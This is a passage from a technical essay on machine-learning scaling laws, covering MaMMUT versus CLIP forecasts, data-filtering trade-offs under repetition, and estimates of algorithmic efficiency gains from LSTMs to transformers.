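This makes the forecast fragile, since floors are hard to measure. The fits to the runs with a constant learning rate give MaMMUT the higher floor, 19.8% against 12.1% for CLIP. In these fits, MaMMUT overtakes CLIP at about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to where it does in the others, but its gain peaks at about 1.8 and CLIP retakes the lead at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Runs with a constant rate end at a lower accuracy, so their floors aren't the best that either method can do. Still, the two sets of runs lead to very different forecasts for budgets only a few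 times larger than anyone tested.

The CLIP curve may also be easier to beat than it should be, because Nezhurina and colleagues enlarged the text network along with the image network, as earlier studies had done. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that scaling both equally can lower zero-shot accuracy, and describes two designs that match the standard ViT-B/16 with 30% to 55% fewer parameters. MaMMUT might need more compute to overtake a better-proportioned CLIP, although it might benefit from the same change.

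### The prediction that missed

To test their fits, Nezhurina and colleagues left out the largest runs and predicted their results from the smaller ones. They then extrapolated to 12.8 billion captioned pictures, four times as many as in any run used to fit the curves. They trained and released the large MaMMUT model, and Gadre and colleagues had already trained the matching CLIP model.

| Network | Pictures seen | Passes over the data | Predicted accuracy (95% interval) | Measured |
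|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 3.07 billion | 2 | 75.9% (75.1 to 76.6) | 76.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 3.07 billion | 2 | 77.9% (77.0 to 78.9) | 78.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion | 9 | 79.6% (78.8 to 80.4) | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT, ViT-L/14 | 3.07 billion | 2 | 77.7% (77.1 to 78.3) | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT, ViT-H/14 | 3.07 billion | 2 | 80.1% (79.3 to 80.9) | 79.4% |
| MaMMUT, ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion | 9 | 82.0% (81.5 to 82.6) | 80.3% |

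At the largest scale, the prediction for CLIP was off by 0.4 points, well within the interval. The prediction for MaMMUT was off by 1.7 points, about three times the distance from the prediction to the edge of its interval. The intervals cover uncertainty in the formula's parameters but not in the formula itself, so they are probably too narrow for long extrapolations.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to repeated data. The predictions assume that most pictures are new, but both large runs passed over the same 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition on SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. Each run used 100 billion pairs in total. Zero-shot ImageNet error was 24.9% when all the pairs were different, 25.6% with 10 billion different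 pairs and 29.6% with 1 billion. Ten passes over the data thus raised error by 0.7 points, which is consistent with CLIP's small shortfall but less than half of MaMMUT's.

Repeating training data could hurt MaMMUT more than CLIP, but the difference in model size seems too small to explain a shortfall four times as large. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that repetition does more damage to language models when the model is larger or there is less unique data, and MaMMUT's ViT-L/14 has only 19% more parameters than CLIP's.

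An overoptimistic curve explains the miss at least as well as repeated data does. After only two passes over the data, MaMMUT's ViT-H/14 was already 0.7 points below its prediction, while CLIP's beat its prediction. The same paper also extrapolates from the number of training images instead of compute, and this predicts 79.9% for MaMMUT at the same budget, with an interval of 79.5% to 80.4%. The released model's 80.3% is within that interval without any allowance for repetition. A run on 12.8 billion different pairs would help to separate the two explanations, but the open datasets in the study are too small for one.

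Whatever its cause, MaMMUT's shortfall removes most of the claimed advantage. CLIP would have needed 2.9 times the released model's budget of 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the predicted 82.0%. (The table of gains lists 2.2 because it counts from CLIP's budget, not MaMMUT's.) For the 80.3% that MaMMUT reached, the gain is about 1.1, or 1.4 if one also lowers CLIP's curve by the 0.4 points by which CLIP missed its own prediction. In the actual runs, the gain rises from below 1 to about 1.8, then falls as the data start to repeat. MaMMUT's lead above the crossing looks real, but there is little evidence that it keeps growing.

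### Better data as a second source of gains

*Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (Cherti et al., 2022) found that identical CLIP networks improve with scale at different rates depending on their training data. Nezhurina and colleagues confirmed this with many more runs. Training on DataComp gives better ImageNet classification than training on Re-LAION, while the two datasets are about equal for finding pictures by caption. DFN is the best of the three on both tasks, within the range its runs cover.

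Changing the training data can improve accuracy more than changing the method. A ViT-L/14 trained with CLIP on DataComp reaches 79.2% on ImageNet after seeing about 13 billion images. Switching the method to MaMMUT adds 1.1 points, while switching the dataset to DFN adds 2.2. However, DFN's images were selected with a network trained on ImageNet, so part of DFN's lead comes from ImageNet data.

Gadre and colleagues report an even larger gain. Their ViT-L/14, trained on DataComp, beat a much bigger CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, an earlier collection, with a ninth of the compute. The bigger model was trained for about 15 passes over its data and may have used its compute inefficiently, which would make the ninefold figure too high. But at equal compute and network size, the model trained on DataComp still scored 6.1 points higher than the one trained on LAION-2B.

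### Filters that lose their value

Gadre and colleagues built DataComp by filtering a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs they had collected from the web. A stricter filter leaves better images but fewer of them, so a long training run has to repeat them more often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues tested this trade-off with a fixed pool of 128 million pairs and a ViT-B/32, changing only the length of training.

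One common filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose picture and caption match best according to an existing CLIP model. After 128 million pictures, counting repeats, a model trained on the filtered pairs scored 7.5 points higher than one trained on the unfiltered pool, averaged over 18 tasks. After 450 million, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the unfiltered run overtook the filtered one. By then the filtered run had used each picture about 35 times, and the unfiltered run three or four times.

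Less extreme filters show the same shift. With T-MARS, which hides any text in a picture before scoring it, the best choice for ImageNet was the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million pictures, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. These boundaries come from a model in which error falls as a power of the number of pictures seen, but the exponent shrinks with each repetition:

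$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here b is the exponent for pictures the network has not seen, k is the number of times it has already seen a picture, and τ is the number of repetitions that halves the exponent. The magnitude of b is 0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If τ were 5, the best tenth's exponent would fall to the fourth-best tenth's starting value after about four repetitions. After that, fresh pictures from the fourth-best tenth would be the better choice.

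Goyal and colleagues caution that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool, because CLIP learns from comparisons between pairs and a pool ten times larger allows a hundred times as many comparisons. They also kept the batch size fixed, although it affects CLIP's results considerably.

Gadre and colleagues seem to contradict them, having found that the ranking of filters stays largely the same across four budgets, the largest more than 10,000 times the smallest. But their pool grows in proportion to the number of pictures seen in training, so a filter that keeps 10% of the pool repeats each picture ten times at every budget. Larger budgets therefore don't leave a strict filter with too little data. The two results are consistent if a filter's value depends on the amount of training relative to the size of the pool. Its gain can then hold at any budget while there is enough fresh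 data, and shrinks once that data runs out.

*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) studies networks that learn from pictures without labels or captions, using their own outputs as targets. For these networks, more repetition can help, make no difference or hurt, and a smaller random subset sometimes beats the full pool. This suggests that repeated pictures aren't always worse than new ones of the same quality.

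Most of the follow-up has been in language models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filter keeps the top 3% of documents at 10²⁰ FLOP but the top 30% at 10²³, even when no document repeats. If that is right, running out of good data isn't the only reason to filter less. The 10²³ figure is an extrapolation, however, because the runs stop at 10²² FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a similar experiment that found no clear trend after accounting for noise, and suggests that the extrapolation explains the disagreement. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that, at budgets spanning several orders of magnitude, several passes over strictly filtered text can beat a single pass over the ten times larger collection it came from.

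*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the limit of looser filtering by comparing five filters with no filter. On a pool of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unfiltered text was the worst choice at small budgets and the best at large ones. A model with 15 million parameters did better with four of the five filters than with unfiltered text, however long it trained, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on unfiltered text. Larger pools delay the reversal. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass over the 670 million tokens but ten passes over a pool of 10 billion.

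For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to outperform text passed through a standard filter once training reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a thousand times the highest estimate for any training run of 2026. They extrapolated from pools at least 24,000 times smaller than the full collection, and they still expect filtering to help at today's budgets.

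## Language models: an efficiency gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether efficiency gains depend on scale, using text rather than images. They compared two kinds of language model, both of which learn to predict the next token. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses attention to access every earlier token directly. The transformer needed less compute to reach the same performance, and its advantage grew with the compute budget. The figures below come from the paper's November 2026 revision and differ from the totals that other papers quote from the first version.

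### The 22,000-fold estimate

The experiment was a response to Ho and colleagues, who had fitted an equation to published language models, much as Erdil and Besiroglu did for vision. It has one term for the number of parameters N and one for the number of training tokens D:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-at} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-bt}$$

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and t is the year. Better algorithms have the same effect as a larger network and more text, and a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. Across a dataset of 231 models, the estimated compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

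Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, this rate would give a roughly 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warn that some innovations may do little at small training budgets.

They also estimated that the transformer itself gave a 7.2-fold gain over other designs at a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 6.6-fold gain at 10²². The two estimates are close because the equation gives transformers the same exponents as every other network, so it cannot represent a gain that grows strongly with compute.

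Other sources report similar rates, but they aren't independent confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three halving times of six to eight months and notes that one of them is for the cost of running a model, not training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

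### What single changes contribute

Gundlach and colleagues first tested how much of the 22,000-fold gain came from individual improvements. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removed one improvement at a time, retuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is an easy threshold, because a model at that loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens (e^5.3).

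| Older choice | Newer choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values after each block | Rescaling them before it | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Fixed wave-shaped position codes | Rotary position codes | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

Undoing all of these choices at once, except the optimizer, gives roughly the transformer of 2017. The separate gains imply that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it is only 1.33 times as efficient by the fitted scaling curves, or 2.7 times by individual training curves. Single-change tests overstate what each improvement contributed because an old component performs worse among new ones than it did in its original design. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which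 would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

The total gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer at this threshold is 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. Published estimates add further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a few of their parts for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenization. Multiplying all four gives 76. Even with these generous allowances, small runs leave a factor of 290 unexplained.

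### Two curves with different slopes

For the scaling experiment, they trained LSTMs and transformers of a dozen or more widths on web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017. To the best results at each budget they fitted

$$\text{loss} = 1.9 + A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is compute in FLOP and 1.9 is the floor for this kind of text, the same for all networks.

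| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so six years of refinements shifted the curve without changing its slope much. The LSTM's curve is clearly shallower. To halve the part of its loss above the floor, an LSTM needs about 31,000 times the compute and a modern transformer about 1,700 times. By the formula for a varying gain, the transformer's advantage grows as the LSTM's budget to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in that budget.

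| Transformer's budget | Gain over the LSTM | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 | Runs of both networks |
| About 10¹⁷ FLOP | 29 | Transformer runs, LSTM curve extended |
| Typical of 2017 | 77 | Both curves extended |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of 2023 | 352 | Both curves extended |

The first row is for the modern transformer. The last row is for a 2017-style transformer that also splits its compute between network size and data in the older way, so the rows aren't strictly one series.

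The gain of 29 is partly an extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs more than 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the transformer in that row, but the largest LSTM trained had 20.5 million parameters and read 820 million tokens, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Within the budgets at which LSTMs were trained, the rounded fit parameters give a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 14 at 10¹⁷. The growth shown directly by the experiment is therefore about a doubling between those two budgets.

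These budgets are as small as those in the AlexNet comparison. EfficientNet-b0 took 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and the LSTM took a little under 10¹⁶ to reach a loss of 5.3. Even the largest transformer run used only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is less than AlexNet used and 1/65,000 of the 2023 budget. An LSTM trained with 352 times the 2023 budget would use 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 45 million times as much as the largest LSTM run in the experiment.

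### Rebuilding the total

A second scale-dependent gain comes from how researchers divide training compute between a larger network and more text. With ten times the compute, a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 calls for a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, named after a language model, calls for a network 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than testing it, by putting both rules into the equation behind the Chinchilla rule and comparing the losses. The calculated gain is a factor of about 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues had calculated a factor of only 2 to 4 for the largest models of their day.

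The total for 2023 is then 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, which matches the published 3,360 apart from rounding. The last factor covers the scale-independent improvements. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

The reconstructed total of 3,360 is 6.5 times short of 22,000. It excludes better datasets and tokenizers, and the published estimates for them (3 and 1.6) would raise it to about 16,000. Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000 from 2012, while Ho and colleagues count from 2014. If the required compute halved every eight months, the gain over the eleven years from 2012 would be 93,000, or 28 times the reconstructed total. The 6.5-fold shortfall is a fair comparison for 2014 to 2023, because the reconstruction includes no progress from before the transformer. Over those nine years,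 a gain of 3,360 means a halving every 9.2 months, well inside Ho and colleagues' interval.

The gains are much smaller at small training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law. Forethought made a similar comparison using the first version's numbers. Holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP reduced the 2017–2025 gain from 21,400-fold to 155-fold and lengthened the halving time from about 7 months to about 13.

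### How much rests on the LSTM's slope

The statistical error on the fitted exponents is at most 0.001, but it covers only the scatter of the points around the line, not the possibility that someone could train LSTMs better. Gundlach and colleagues therefore widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%. When the altered curve is kept at its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 2023 total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but the curve also moves away from the losses they measured, so the narrower range is fairer. Even within that range, the total could explain all of the 22,000 or leave a factor of 45 unexplained. Changing the floor affects the total much less.

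LSTMs may compare poorly partly because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. To make the comparison fairer, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate in the same way for each design and tested two earlier recommendations for LSTMs. Dropout raised the LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5, and adding a second layer made the model worse at every size. They concede that better settings might still narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was far worse than Adam for transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

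This objection is more serious because the learning-rate search stopped at a width of 256, so the rates for the four widest LSTMs were extrapolated. If those rates were poor, the LSTM's curve would flatten among the widest models, which matter most for a forecast.

The vocabulary also matters. With 50,257 possible tokens and a width of 384, the table that holds one list of numbers per token has 19.3 million entries, or 94% of the largest LSTM's parameters, compared with about 43% for the largest transformer. Most of the LSTM's arithmetic therefore went into scoring the vocabulary, and little into the recurrent part that distinguishes the design. In a much wider LSTM, the recurrent part would account for most of the arithmetic, and the slope might be different.

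The design favoured the LSTM by limiting the networks to 128 tokens at a time. Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts, where an LSTM has to store more information in a memory of fixed size.

Outside evidence gives some support for a large gain at 2017 training budgets. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares published translation results. A small transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a model trained with 23 times as much compute, and a larger transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP roughly matched one that took 52 times as much. The paper's range of 20 to 50 is rough, because the model in the second comparison was an ensemble, which inflates the ratio. The range is somewhat below the extrapolated 77-fold gain but well above the 7.9-fold gain for the smallest runs.

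The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size. The figure of 352 mainly shows what the fitted slopes imply if they hold for another five orders of magnitude.

### The same models, improving by 63% or not at all

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with increasing budgets and never changes the method. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

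Both figures are correct. On the fitted exponents, training budgets that grow about 3.5-fold a year are enough to produce the 63% annual rate. Over five years, the measured gain over LSTMs would rise more than 11-fold even if no one improved the algorithms, because larger budgets move the comparison to a scale where the LSTM is relatively less efficient. A rapidly growing gain over an old method is therefore not evidence that current methods are improving.

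The exact 0% depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts networks are twice as efficient at every budget. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. If they are right, the same models would also show some progress against dense transformers, and the total of 3,360 would be too low.

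### A 700-fold fall in training time

One figure seems to conflict with slow progress at small budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, and credits the fall to algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year, and growing budgets can't inflate the gain because the threshold is fixed. The same paper cites Gundlach and colleagues' work as showing 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which would give only 17-fold over seven years.

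Unlike a FLOP count, training time falls with faster chips and fuller use of them, as the training costs on DAWNBench do. It also falls when a run uses more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give the 700-fold figure in a footnote without citing a source, listing the hardware or separating out the gain from chips, so the hardware contribution is unknown. If chips had improved at the pace of Moore's law, they would account for a factor of 11, leaving a factor of about 60, or 1.8-fold a year. If every run used the same chips, the full factor of 700 would come from software, though part of it would still reflect fuller use of the hardware rather than fewer operations.

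Even a factor of 60 would be well above 17, so the figure is a reason to doubt that small-budget progress was as slow as the LSTM experiment suggests. It remains a weak reason until someone publishes the operation counts.

### Data instead of methods

Patel and Han (2026) attribute the gains differently in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because losses on different collections can't be compared fairly, they scored the models on ten relatively easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

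Together the two gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold, about three times as much. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding up separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. The two results can't both be taken at face value as statements about compute. The joint figure is safer because it comes from comparing the full 2019 combination with the full 2025 combination.

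This doesn't contradict the LSTM experiment. The 2019 recipe, GPT-2's, already used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress. But the comparison suggests that their threefold allowance for data may be too small, and that part of the progress Ho and colleagues measured came from better text. Epoch AI also considers it possible that most "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data quality.

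It is uncertain how the two shares would change in larger runs. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. This is consistent with the finding that some filters lose their value in long runs. They also think the main benefit of newer recipes is to make large runs possible. A recipe that keeps a huge network stable may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old recipe is stable too.

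### Methods follow the budgets

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, but they offer another reason for it in an appendix. They start with an extreme case in which capability is

$$\min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 20 does nothing until someone also raises T. In such a world, better ideas without more compute soon stop helping.

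But laboratories may have found methods that suit large compute budgets because they had such budgets, or expected to have them soon. Economists call this directed technical change. A researcher with little compute has no reason to look for a method that helps only at 10²⁵ FLOP, and couldn't test one. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

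On this reading, the gain grows with compute because of what people chose to work on between 2017 and 2023, and the 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is weak evidence of how much progress was possible at that budget. Nobody has observed a long period in which frontier budgets stayed fixed, so the argument hasn't been tested directly. ImageNet gives it some support, since networks designed for phones set three of the five records after AlexNet's.

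The argument also makes past gains harder to use in forecasts, because the gains observed at any budget depend on how many people were trying to improve training at that budget, and on selection bias in published results.

### What applies to image classifiers

The 44-fold series avoids the problem of the reference method because Hernandez and Brown held the accuracy threshold fixed. A different reference method would have changed every gain in the series by the same factor and left the halving time at about 16 months. Their estimate of effective compute does have the problem, because it applies the gain to budgets at which nobody ran the methods of 2012.

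Improvements in vision also yield less together than the product of their separate gains. The separate gains from just three of the proposed causes of the 44-fold improvement multiply to 108. The broader pattern probably holds in vision too, with refinements within a design leaving the slope nearly unchanged while a new design can alter it.

The LSTM's slope does not carry over to image classification. Convolutional networks don't have the fixed memory that plausibly handicaps the LSTM, and in vision the transformer's gain over ResNets stayed near a factor of 2 across a 34-fold range of training budgets. AlexNet is the closer parallel to the LSTM, and it may well have a shallower curve than later networks.

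Another difference is that the language models got more text as they grew, so a fair version of the experiment with AlexNet-style networks would need a larger collection of photographs than ImageNet-1k. At budgets of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, the experiment would take very little compute.
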